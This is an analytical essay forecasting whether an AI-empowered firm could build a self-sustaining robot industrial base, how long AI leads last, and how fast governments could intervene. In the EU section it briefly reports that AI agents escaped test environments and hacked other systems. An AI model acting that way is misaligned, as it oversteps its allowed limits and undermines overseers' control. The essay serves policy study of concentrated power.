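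Todd uses the weight of cars to estimate how many robots car plants could make if they were converted. The world builds about 90 million cars a year, each weighing roughly 1,500 kilograms. If half of that weight went into 80-kilogram robots, the same plants would make about 840 million robots a year. In the discussion under Todd's estimate, Kokotajlo guessed that output could reach a billion robots a year within about a year of superintelligence.

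Readers there raised several objections. A robot has far more motors and joints for its weight than a car. A billion robots a year might need ten times the world's current lithium output. A car that ran 20 hours a day would cover a million miles in three years, 22 times the American average, so robots working those hours would need constant repair. The shortage of precision gears is a more immediate problem, since a converted car plant does not make them.

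The forecast dates have changed several times. They moved later during 2025, and by September Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo moved the expected arrival of an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would give up its human programmers to keep. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) calculates that AI was advancing at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. It also adds a step that the model had left out, the time needed to retrain an AI after improving its software. This addition made very fast progress less likely in the model.

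The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a plan for slowing AI down, projects that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing. If robots followed a year later, as in the original scenario, robot production would reach a million a month around the end of 2031. These revisions are based on evidence about software, such as coding speed and AI revenue, and the part about factories is still untested.

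### Three cases for one firm

The next timetable starts on 1 January 2028, when a firm gets AI that can do engineering and planning better than any human organisation. That is on the early side of the forecasts above. The firm aims for $1 trillion of plant, run mostly by robots, that has built a second set of the same size. Outsiders may supply up to about 5% of the second set by cost, including EUV machines. Once it reaches that goal, the firm has a largely self-sustaining industrial base. The government neither helps nor interferes beyond requiring ordinary permits.

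The steps in the first five rows can happen at the same time. The times come from earlier sections where those give estimates for an input, and the rest are judgements.

| Step | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for $1 trillion of plant | 2.1 years: budget starts at Alphabet's present capital spending and doubles yearly | 4.9 years: budget stays level | 6.7 years: level budget, and a tenth of the plant wears out each year |
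| 20 GW of power | 2.6 years: twice the additions in the earlier power plan | 3.2 years: the earlier plan | 4.9 years: half the additions, all a year late |
| Chip factory with a licensed process | 2.5 years: machines arrive on time | 4 years: machines arrive late | 6 years: AI saves little time |
| Magnets, bearings and machine tools | 3 years: existing mine, quick deliveries | 5 years: normal waits for equipment | 7 years: China cuts the firm off |
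| Robots to replace 2.4 million workers | 2.7 years | 5.3 years | 8.6 years |
| **Longest of the five** | **3 years** | **5.3 years** | **8.6 years** |
| Getting the plants to full output | 0.5 years | 1 year | 2 years |
| Building the second set | 1.2 years | 2.3 years | 4 years: people still do some of the work |
| **Total** | **4.7 years** | **8.6 years** | **14.6 years** |
| **Date** | **September 2032** | **August 2036** | **August 2042** |

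The robot row has two parts. First, someone has to make a robot that is durable and skilled enough for ordinary factory work, which takes one year in the fast case, two in the middle case and four in the slow case. Then makers have to build enough of them. If yearly output starts at p and grows at a continuous rate r, the time they need to make N robots is

time = ln(1 + rN/p) / r

World robot output starts at 200,000 a year in every case. In the middle case, it reaches 2.25 million a year after three years, the midpoint of the range Denain and Rivière think clearly achievable, so r is 0.81. The firm needs 1.6 million robots and gets half of world output, so N is 3.2 million and the wait is 3.3 years. In the fast case, output reaches 7.5 million a year and each robot matches a worker, so the firm needs only 550,000 robots and waits 1.7 years. In the slow case, output reaches 1.5 million a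 year, the firm gets only a quarter of it, and the wait is 4.6 years.

In the middle case, the robot row finishes last and so determines when the project finishes. Adding electricity twice as fast or finishing the chip factory a year sooner would not bring that date forward. A firm content to keep buying chips could drop the chip factory row without changing the date. Faster robot production would help only a little. If makers were already producing 500,000 robots a year when the robots became good enough, the robot row would shrink by a year, but the project would finish only about four months earlier, because the firm would still be waiting for its magnets and machine tools.

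This also makes the middle date more likely to slip than to come early. The steps for robots, materials and money all finish within half a year of one another. If each had an independent, even chance of being on time, there would be only a one-in-eight chance that all three were. But some plants could start building others before the last robots arrived, which would save some months.

If being self-sustaining also required the firm to make its own lithography and other chipmaking machines, that would take at least eight years, even with far better AI. Chips would then be the last requirement the firm met, and the fast case would move from 2032 to 2037.

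There would be enough electricity at first, but in the fast case, a firm that kept doubling its plant every 14 months would outgrow its power supply about three and a half years after completing the second set, unless it was making its own generating equipment by then. Overtaking the whole United States would take longer than building the base. If the firm kept up the pace at which it built the second set and the country grew 3% a year, the firm would pass the country's $50 trillion of capital in late 2038 in the fast case and around 2050 in the middle case.

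A later start pushes back every date. If AI of the required quality arrived in 2030, the three dates would become 2034, 2038 and 2044, unless the firm had placed its orders in advance.

### How other forecasts compare

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* gives two forecasts for a related milestone, the point at which AI systems could maintain and expand their own hardware if every human died. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI-testing organisation METR, thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance at under 10% within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

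Their milestone is harder than the one in the table because it allows no human staff or imported parts, but easier because the machines could belong to many companies. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would delay automation within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities. She expects that companies will by then have used earlier systems to automate much of their supply chain.

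Lee's main evidence is the slow spread of robots that already work. He visited the delivery-robot company Starship six years before the interview and thought its robots would soon be everywhere. They worked well, but the company has grown far more slowly than he expected. He also points to knowledge that nobody has written down, such as the settings that keep a particular machine in a Taiwanese fab running. He thinks restarting the fabs could take decades if all the world's chip workers vanished.

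Starship sold cheap deliveries at low margins, so it is a poor guide to a firm with a trillion dollars and a strong reason to hurry. Lee's point about repairs is more relevant, because robots that broke down every week would keep the firm on the slow timetable however much it spent. Cotra's estimate of a couple of years looks too short for a single firm that needs new mines, power plants and gear factories, though it might be right for software and for plants that already exist.

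### Tracking the slowest step

An official following such a firm could draw up the same table and update it every few months, replacing estimates with actual delivery dates. By early 2029, a firm on the fast timetable would have robots that last thousands of hours in ordinary factories, and would already have placed large orders for gears, magnet-making equipment and machine tools. Early progress on a step with slack, such as opening a chip factory ahead of schedule, should not change the forecast.

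The firm's spending is another clue to which step is holding it up, because a well-run company pays extra for speed mainly on that step. If it starts paying large premiums for gears after years of paying them for turbines, its main shortage has probably moved from power to robots. If finished buildings stand empty quarter after quarter for lack of the same part, the firm has not solved the shortage of that part.

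## How long a lead in AI would last

Leads in AI have recently lasted months, but a firm would need its AI to stay ahead from January 2028 until September 2032 on the fast timetable, and until August 2036 in the middle case. If rivals caught up sooner, they could design robots and plan factories just as well, and the firm would have to finish its build-up as one competitor among several.

### The gap in late 2026

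The usual measure compares closed models, which only their developers control, with open-weight ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open model's score on a broad index and finds the date when a publicly available closed model first matched or beat it. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

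The gap is wider in some fields. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that the best open model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3, matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. For slightly older models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs, open models were about seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

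These figures may be too low. Developers can train a model on the questions in a public test, or on similar ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Raschka's method also treats an open model as equal to a closed model that may be better. By that method, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in July 2024, which is exactly how long OpenAI's GPT-4o had been out. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, says the first open model to match GPT-4o came that December, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

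Rival developers of closed models are closer to one another. In October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's general index, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). By 11 November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In May Epoch AI had found that open models trailed by 8 points on average, or four months, so Google, 8 points behind Anthropic, was perhaps four months behind.

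All these dates record when the public could use a model, and its developer has it earlier. A company may also hold back its strongest model for testing or for its own use. If a firm used a model privately for six months before release, an open model three months behind that release would be nine months behind the firm. But rivals have unreleased models too. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot was selling access to the model on 23 October, 12 days before it released the weights. Outsiders cannot compare the companies' best private models, which is the comparison that matters.

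### What a head start is worth

Even the largest of these gaps, ten months, is much shorter than the 4.7 years in the fast timetable. A firm could still benefit from starting early. Suppose a rival gets equally good AI after some lag, begins with the same amount of capital and then grows at the same rate. The firm's capital will exceed the rival's by a factor of

2^(lag / doubling time)

| Doubling time of capital | 3-month lag | 7-month lag | 12-month lag |
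|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8 times | 128 times | 4,096 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2.2 times | 4 times |
| 14 months | 1.16 times | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| 28 months | 1.08 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |

If industrial capital doubles every 14 months, a firm with a three-month lead will have 16% more of it than a rival, and that percentage will never grow. With two such rivals, the firm would own 37% of the three firms' combined capital. A lead as short as today's would be decisive only if industrial capital could double in weeks.

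The firm could extend a short lead by booking scarce supplies early. If it bought several years of output from the makers of precision gears and gas turbines before rivals knew what to order, those rivals would have to wait much longer than three months for their own. The firm would have to pay up front, and large orders would reveal its plan.

### Davidson's case for a growing lead

The table assumes steady growth rates. In the Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the world, Davidson argues that growth would keep speeding up after AGI, as countries turned more and more output into AI and robots. His illustration uses the equation

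Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. An economy that follows this path grows at the rate kY, so one that is twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose one country has eight times the output of another, as the United States does compared with Britain, and is initially growing at 4% a year. Its output would be 36 times the other's after 20 years and 176 times after 24. It would become infinite in year 25, so the equation can describe only a limited period.

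Davidson accepts that trade weakens this argument, because countries that trade extensively grow more like a single economy. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output, and the United States produces only about a quarter. Davidson thinks an AI lead could raise the American share above half, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar increase would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

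No country makes everything it needs, so a leader that stopped trading would lose output. Davidson argues that it could accept a temporary loss. If ending trade cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, a country that had produced more than half of the world's output would still do so. The leader could also reduce trade gradually, or threaten to end it to get better terms.

The threefold loss is only an illustration. At growth rates that look achievable, such as the economy doubling every 14 months, recovering from it would take 22 months. Recovery could take much longer if the leader lost access to chipmaking machines, which would take at least eight years to replace even with far better AI.

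### Diffusion and foreign factories

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Followers can copy technologies that the leader had to discover. When OpenAI announced o1, an early reasoning model, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power per question. Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar models much easier to build. Customers can also train their own models on the output of an AI they pay to use, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

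A government could try to stop its technology from spreading by banning sales abroad, but this would block its own companies' most profitable business. Those companies would also risk losing customers to Chinese competitors. Davidson thinks a country could outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology at home.

Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American AI would be most valuable to companies that already had factories and workers, so AI firms would compete to serve them. Davidson imagines an American superintelligence telling workers in Germany how to build advanced robots with their existing machines. The first robots would then be in Germany, where they would build the next generation. A single AI supplier might take most of the profit by charging monopoly prices, but if several suppliers competed,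 the German manufacturers could keep most of it.

### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose *AI 2027* scenario has robots multiplying soon after superintelligence arrives, thinks the leader's technology would spread to rivals too slowly to matter. Engineers need months or years to buy a new product, take it apart and work out how to make it. If the leader's research ran at 100 times the normal speed, it would make a century of ordinary progress in the year a rival spent copying a product, and the copy would be obsolete by the time it was finished. He also expects leaks to stop, because AIs would do the secret work and spies would have no human staff to recruit.

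Davidson answered that copying would speed up too if the copiers had good AI, which European companies could rent from the United States or China. Kokotajlo replied that an AI six months behind would be badly outclassed during an intelligence explosion, and read *AI 2027* as implying a roughly hundredfold gap in research speed between that AI and the leader's. Davidson accepted that reverse engineering might be too slow during that period. But he argued that followers would get AI nearly as good as the leader's once software progress levelled off, and would have time to catch up if the industrial explosion still had years to run. Kokotajlo expects the intelligence and industrial explosions to overlap, so that by the time software progress levelled off, the leader would already own more than half of the industry that mattered for further growth.

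Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how fast factories can multiply, and the evidence favours Davidson. AI could speed up research a hundredfold without making concrete set or wafers move through a fab a hundred times faster. If plants double every 14 months, a rival that takes a year to copy a robot falls less than one doubling behind. Kokotajlo's conclusion would follow if superintelligence found a much faster way to make things. He puts the chance that it could develop something like self-copying nanomachines in under three months at between 5% and 50%, and Davidson agrees that the chance is above 5%.

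### From a country to a firm

A firm could keep its technology from leaking more easily than a country could, because it is a single organization. It could sell its AI's services without revealing how the AI works, as Google does with search, and instruct the AI not to help customers copy the firm's products. But each deal it refused for fear of helping a rival would cost it revenue it needed for chips and factories.

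The argument from size works against a firm, because if growth depended on size, the rest of the world would pull away from it. Anthropic's annual revenue, at its latest rate, is less than 0.1% of world output, which is roughly $100 trillion. A firm would have to grow far faster than the rest of the world, using technology that nobody else had, until it was large enough to do without everyone else. That is why Davidson's calculation for a single company depends so heavily on a monopoly.

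The point about foreign factories also becomes stronger, because other people own nearly all the factories in the firm's own country too. Davidson notes that their owners might demand a large share of the gains. ASML, for instance, could refuse to work with the leading AI firm and wait six months for the next one. Kokotajlo thinks the leader could get around this by buying ASML, hiring away its staff and suppliers, or stealing its data. But governments could block a purchase, and the Chinese project to copy ASML's machine shows how little time former employees and stolen know-how can save.

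### RAND's model of a lead that feeds on itself

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) asks when a lead in AI would keep growing by itself. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that widens itself so quickly that followers cannot feasibly restore the balance in time.

The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in technology (how good their AI is), deployment (how much they use it) and hardware (how much AI they can run). Together with ordinary capital, these determine the gap in income. The gaps are logarithms, so a gap of 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. Once the initial head start has faded, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the yearly changes are

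change in technology gap = λ × technology gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap − d × deployment gap

change in hardware gap = μ × income gap − h × hardware gap

- λ is negative if followers catch up by copying, and positive if better AI helps its owner improve AI faster.
- β is how much an economy learns from using AI.
- ρ is how much better AI increases its use.
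- μ is how strongly extra income turns into extra hardware.
- d and h are how fast the deployment and hardware gaps close by themselves.

A positive λ is enough on its own to make the lead grow. Experience can also make it grow, if β × ρ is larger than the strength of copying multiplied by d. For example, if the technology and deployment gaps would each close at 20% a year if left alone, the lead still grows when β × ρ exceeds 0.04, as it does when β and ρ are both 0.3.

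A shortage of hardware may protect the leader, even though it slows both sides. It slows the leader because an economy cannot use AI, or learn from using it, without chips to run it. It also holds back the follower, which has less income to spend on chips. The leader can use its income to buy more hardware, run more AI, learn from it and earn still more.

A shortage of computing capacity already affects Chinese developers. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it had run out of capacity, according to Krywko (2026) in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72% of the world's AI computing has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. But several American companies share that 72%, and Moonshot got around some of its shortage by releasing Kimi's weights so that others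 could run the model on their own machines.

Hardware protects a leading firm only while the firm keeps buying more. The amount of AI computing added each quarter doubles about every nine months. If the total installed grows at the same pace, a firm that owned half of it and then spent nine months' budget on factories instead of computing would see its share fall to 25%.

### What the simulations found

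Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years in each run, drawing the uncertain values at random and giving the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The economies converged in 20% to 24% of runs, depending on the head start and the speed of investment. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in 39% to 62% of runs. A gap that large after 20 years means the leader grew about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower.

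According to Sytsma's summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, self-improving AI was present in 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. The median time to reach that gap was about 10 years with self-improving AI and 14.5 years without it. With fast investment, extending the head start from 3 months to 24 raised the share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap only from 46% to 62%.

The study also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" means restricting the leader's access to advanced chips, supply chains and infrastructure. The table shows how often this prevented a hundredfold gap within 20 years in runs that would otherwise have reached one.

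| Strength of denial | With self-improving AI | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3% | 30% |
| Medium | 6% | 68% |
| Strong | 12% | 93% |

Strong denial that began well before the fivefold gap worked in about a quarter of the runs with self-improving AI. Discouraging other countries from adopting the leader's AI, a milder policy, hardly ever worked in those runs and worked in at most 19% of the runs without self-improvement. The figures for the runs without self-improvement come from only about 80 cases.

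### How much the model can tell a forecaster

The shares depend on the ranges from which Sytsma drew each value, so they are not probabilities. The range for λ, the self-improvement parameter, matters most. Sytsma drew λ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it is positive in five runs out of eight. In the model's equations, a lead eventually grows whenever λ is positive, so most of the divergence follows from the choice of range.

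In the model, a lead in AI usually becomes overwhelming if AI improves itself and rarely does otherwise. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs would have had a positive λ, and 1,942 of those (roughly 78%) reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, 82 (about 5%) reached that gap, and more than half converged.

Nobody has measured λ for AI this capable. Sytsma bases the upper limit of 0.50 on estimates that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months, a continuous growth rate of 1.4 a year. Automated research might quadruple that rate, adding 4.2. Sytsma then assumes that half of software progress counts towards the quality of technology and that the leader keeps a quarter of its gain after copying, which gives 4.2 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.5. If the leader kept only a tenth, the upper limit would be about 0.2, and λ would be positive in about 40% of runs instead of 63%.

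The model also fits a firm less well than a country. A bloc keeps the income that its AI generates, while a firm shares it with customers, lenders and the tax office. The two blocs do not trade goods, so the model leaves out the foreign factories that worry Davidson. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely. A firm trying to acquire factories would start while people still did most manual work, when better AI adds less to output. Sytsma's appendix shows that the feedback from deployment is weaker while human labour still matters.

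A firm's lead is likely to last longer than it takes to build its factories only if, for years, its AI improves itself faster than rivals can copy the improvements. Otherwise, the firm should plan on competitors having similar AI well before its robots and power plants are ready.

### Telling a lasting lead from a short one

An assessor should track how long rivals take to match each of the leader's new models, using tests whose questions are kept private. A lag that grows from three months to six and then to twelve over successive generations would suggest that the lead is helping the leader pull further ahead. One unusually long gap could just mean that a rival's training run failed.

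Officials would need information from inside the companies to do this well. Each developer could privately report when any of its models, released or not, first reached a given score. The reports should also include how much computing went into each improvement. If the firm's progress kept accelerating while its computing grew at the same pace as its rivals', self-improvement would be the likely cause. If the firm merely bought more chips than its rivals, the lead would depend on its budget.

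The firm would be keeping its industrial lead if competitors that bought its robots could not make equivalents two or three years later. It would be losing that lead if they sold good copies within a year, or if its own plants could switch to another company's AI with no drop in output.

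## Whether governments would act in time

A firm whose lead lasted for years would still have to build its factories under a government that could stop it. To stop the firm, the government would have to notice what was happening, decide to act and put its decision into effect. The US government did all three within days or months in two disputes with Anthropic in 2026, but its antitrust case over Google's search engine took more than five years from complaint to final judgment.

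### Quick action against Anthropic

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, reports that the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 model on 12 June 2026, three days after its launch. The restriction followed a warning from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters. Commerce told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to Fable or its more powerful relative, Mythos. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

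On 26 June Commerce eased the order for some users of Mythos. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Commerce withdrew the whole order on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards. Access returned the next day, but Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement.

The order's legal basis was new. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies and on a rule about foreign military intelligence. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and since 2009 it had advised companies that remote access to software was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued, but the order lasted only 18 days, and few lawsuits finish that quickly. Just Security,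 a legal journal, had argued that courts would immediately block mandatory licensing if no law authorized it, but Commerce got much the same result by using an existing law in a new way.

On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July the government cleared a wider release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government now licenses new models in practice, although the president's order of 2 June said it created no such requirement.

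The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over what the military could do with Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post based on the court's opinion, gives the dates. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow any lawful use, but Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept, and it refused. On 3 March he declared its products a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove them within 180 days. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) says Anthropic was the first American company to receive this designation.

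Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation, though it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). In August a California judge struck down a parallel designation made under a different law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her finding that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic". On 25 September the Washington court upheld the original designation by two votes to one. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree. The original designation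 stayed in force for the 200 days between the lawsuit and the ruling.

Neither action did much to stop Anthropic growing. Its revenue kept rising, and it completed its record share sale two months after losing in court. Both orders limited who could use its software, but neither took away its computers or money, or tested whether the government could stop a building programme.

### Cases that took years

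The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly on 20 October 2020. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) records that the court found against Google on 5 August 2024, ruled on remedies on 2 September 2025 and issued the judgment that December. American regulators had closed an earlier investigation of Google's search business in January 2013 without suing.

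The judgment requires Google to share some search data with competitors and limits its deals for default placement to one year. It also covers Google's generative AI products but does not break up the company. Both sides have appealed and asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

A second case, over Google's advertising technology, took three years and eight months from complaint to remedy. That judge also refused to break up the company, in a ruling released in September 2026. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, calls both remedies too weak for the offences, though his employer had filed briefs supporting the government. American enforcers have now failed in all three attempts to break up big technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech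 Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

Environmental disputes over plants that are already running are also slow. In the Southaven case, the NAACP sued eight months after SpaceXAI began installing its turbines, and after another eight months the court has not decided whether the company broke the law.

Officials can act faster before construction starts. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a proposed large data centre, seven weeks after the county had approved the land sale. The developer changed the design and continued the project outside the city.

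The table splits these responses into three steps. It also includes the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021.

| Case | Noticing | Deciding | Taking effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control order | 3 days, including the decision | – | Almost at once |
| Pentagon designation | Under a month | 1 to 2 months | Up to 6 months |
| Southaven turbines | 8 months | 8 months so far | About a year, by the company's estimate |
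| Google search | Years | 3.8 years | 1.3 years to final judgment, with appeals pending |
| EU AI Act | – | 3.3 years | 2 more years before the Commission could enforce its rules for general-purpose AI |

A government would probably need three months to a year to recognise a large industrial build-up from equipment orders, permit applications and satellite images. If officials could use powers they already had, they might decide within two months and enforce the decision within another six. The whole response would then take three to 20 months. If they first had to win a court case or pass a new law, deciding would take three to four years and enforcement one or two more, for a total of about four to seven years.

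### Tools that could slow a factory

| Tool | What it could do | What it needs in law | Speed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits | Stop or delay plants and power stations | Existing environmental and zoning laws | Weeks before construction, often years afterwards |
| Export controls | Block foreign sales and foreign staff's access to technology | A Commerce Department order under existing law | 3 days in June 2026 |
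| Import controls | Block or tax foreign machines, metals and robots | Usually a Commerce investigation of up to 270 days, then a decision by the president | Under 5 months for copper in 2025 |
| Merger review | Stop purchases of manufacturers | A court order, if the companies will not give up the deal | 30 days for a first review, often a year for a contested deal |
| Defense Production Act | Put government orders ahead of the firm's at its suppliers | A finding that national defence needs the goods, and renewal by Congress every few years | Weeks |
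| Taxation | Take part of the money for expansion | An act of Congress | Six weeks from House vote to signature in 2025 |

Import controls and the Defense Production Act look most useful against a firm in a hurry, because they work through its suppliers. The government could require makers of turbines, transformers or machine tools to fill military orders first, and the firm would have to wait longer for its own. In March 2020 President Trump used the act to order General Motors to make ventilators. The company delivered the first ones about three weeks later, although it had started preparing before the order.

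Merger review would not stop a firm that built its own plants. Antitrust law also forbids companies to win or keep a monopoly by improper means, but it lets them grow to any size by investing their own money. A firm that obeyed the law and got its permits could expand for years without giving prosecutors a case.

The government could also seize the factories. A president can take control of plants overnight but needs authority from Congress to keep them. President Truman took over most of the American steel industry on 8 April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled 55 days later that Congress had not given him the authority to do so, and the companies got their mills back.

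### What the European Union can do

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to inspect general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to an August report in The Next Web. Anthropic's maximum fine would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter rate of revenue. That is small relative to its cash reserves, and losing access to the European market would hurt the company far more.

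The Commission has yet to use these powers fully. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that formal investigations could begin that month, about five months after the OpenAI incident in July. Some lawyers think the Commission has no power over such tests because the act exempts research.

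Europe's strongest leverage over an American firm's physical expansion is probably the Dutch government's control over exports of ASML's EUV machines. The Netherlands has never allowed one to be exported to China. The EU's AI Act regulates models, so it gives the European Commission no authority over a factory in Texas.

### Why factories give a government time

A firm can copy software to another country in minutes, but it cannot move a steelworks. Large plants show up in satellite images, and they need land, power lines and thousands of deliveries. A government can slow them down without shutting them all, by holding up a grid connection or a shipment of machine tools, as China held up shipments of magnets in 2025.

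A government would also have some time to act after the firm's growth became obvious. The table shows how long it would have before the firm's capital equalled that of the rest of the country, given the fraction of the country's capital the firm held when the government noticed. The figures leave out the country's own growth, which would add a little time.

| Doubling time | Noticed at one fiftieth | Noticed at one eighth | Noticed at one half |
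|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 months | 3 months | 1 month |
| 14 months | 6.6 years | 3.5 years | 14 months |
| 28 months | 13 years | 7 years | 2.3 years |

At the doubling times that look achievable, a government that noticed when the firm had an eighth of the country's capital would still have time to use its existing powers several times. It might not have time for a court case as long as Google's. The physical bottlenecks therefore give a government that is willing to act enough time, and more than enough if it starts early.

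### Why a government might not use the time

The government may want the factories. In its AI plan, the Trump administration promises to remove "red tape and onerous regulation", as the law firm Spencer Fane notes. In July 2025 the president ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centres that use more than 100 megawatts, and for the power plants and chip production that support them. That month he also signed a tax law that lets companies deduct the full cost of many new factories in the first year. The Pentagon became a large shareholder in the rare-earth company MP Materials. When the NAACP sued over the Southaven turbines, the Justice Department sided with SpaceXAI.

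The same administration restricted Anthropic's models, so it did not always favor AI companies. But its restrictions covered models and their use, and its policy was to speed up construction. The June order is therefore good evidence that Washington can act quickly, but only weak evidence that it would stop a factory.

Rivalry with China gives the US government more reason to hold back. Stratfor, a geopolitical research company, warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that even the limits on new models could slow American companies and help Chinese ones. A firm could make the same argument against limits on its factories, and the argument would be stronger if they made weapons. The government also promotes AI sales abroad through a programme that Winter-Levy and Tawil, in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026), criticise for approving deals that companies would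 have made anyway.

A government that relies on the firm would find it harder to act. Commerce first eased the June order for a group that included operators and defenders of critical infrastructure, which suggests that cutting them off was disruptive. The Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, even though other companies could supply AI. An official can test for this dependence by making one department switch suppliers and timing the change. Repeated exceptions to a government's own orders would be another sign of dependence.

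Companies also spend heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Neither campaign was about self-copying factories. A firm with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake could spend far more.

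Even a government with no conflict of interest might not know when to act. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises the June order as arbitrary because the government had not agreed on a threshold for what made a model too dangerous. The rules were still unclear in October. In Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) points out that the government had not released its framework for reviewing new models, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Factories are a harder problem because each new plant may be legal, popular and only slightly larger than the last. Congress has no figure, such as a share of national electricity use or machine-tool purchases, at which it would review a firm's expansion, but it could set one in advance.

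### Comparing the three spans

| Span | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Building a largely self-sustaining industrial base | 4.7 years if all goes well, 8.6 in the middle case |
| Life of a lead in AI | 3 to 10 months at present, possibly years if AI improves itself quickly |
| Government response with existing powers | 3 to 20 months |
| Government response through courts or new laws | 4 to 7 years |

On present evidence, rivals would have similar AI before the firm finished its first power plants, and the government could buy from them instead. A single firm becomes a serious danger to the state only if its lead lasts much longer than that, so the two cases below assume it does.

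Both cases also use the fast timetable, in which the firm gets its AI in January 2028, completes its industrial base in September 2032 and passes the country in capital in late 2038.

In the first case, large orders for gears and machine tools appear in early 2029, and officials treat them as a warning. Even if they need the full 20 months, they can restrict the firm's supplies by autumn 2030, two years before the industrial base is complete and eight years before the firm passes the country. If they have to go through the courts and need seven years, they finish in early 2036. The firm has its base by then, but it is still more than two years from passing the country.

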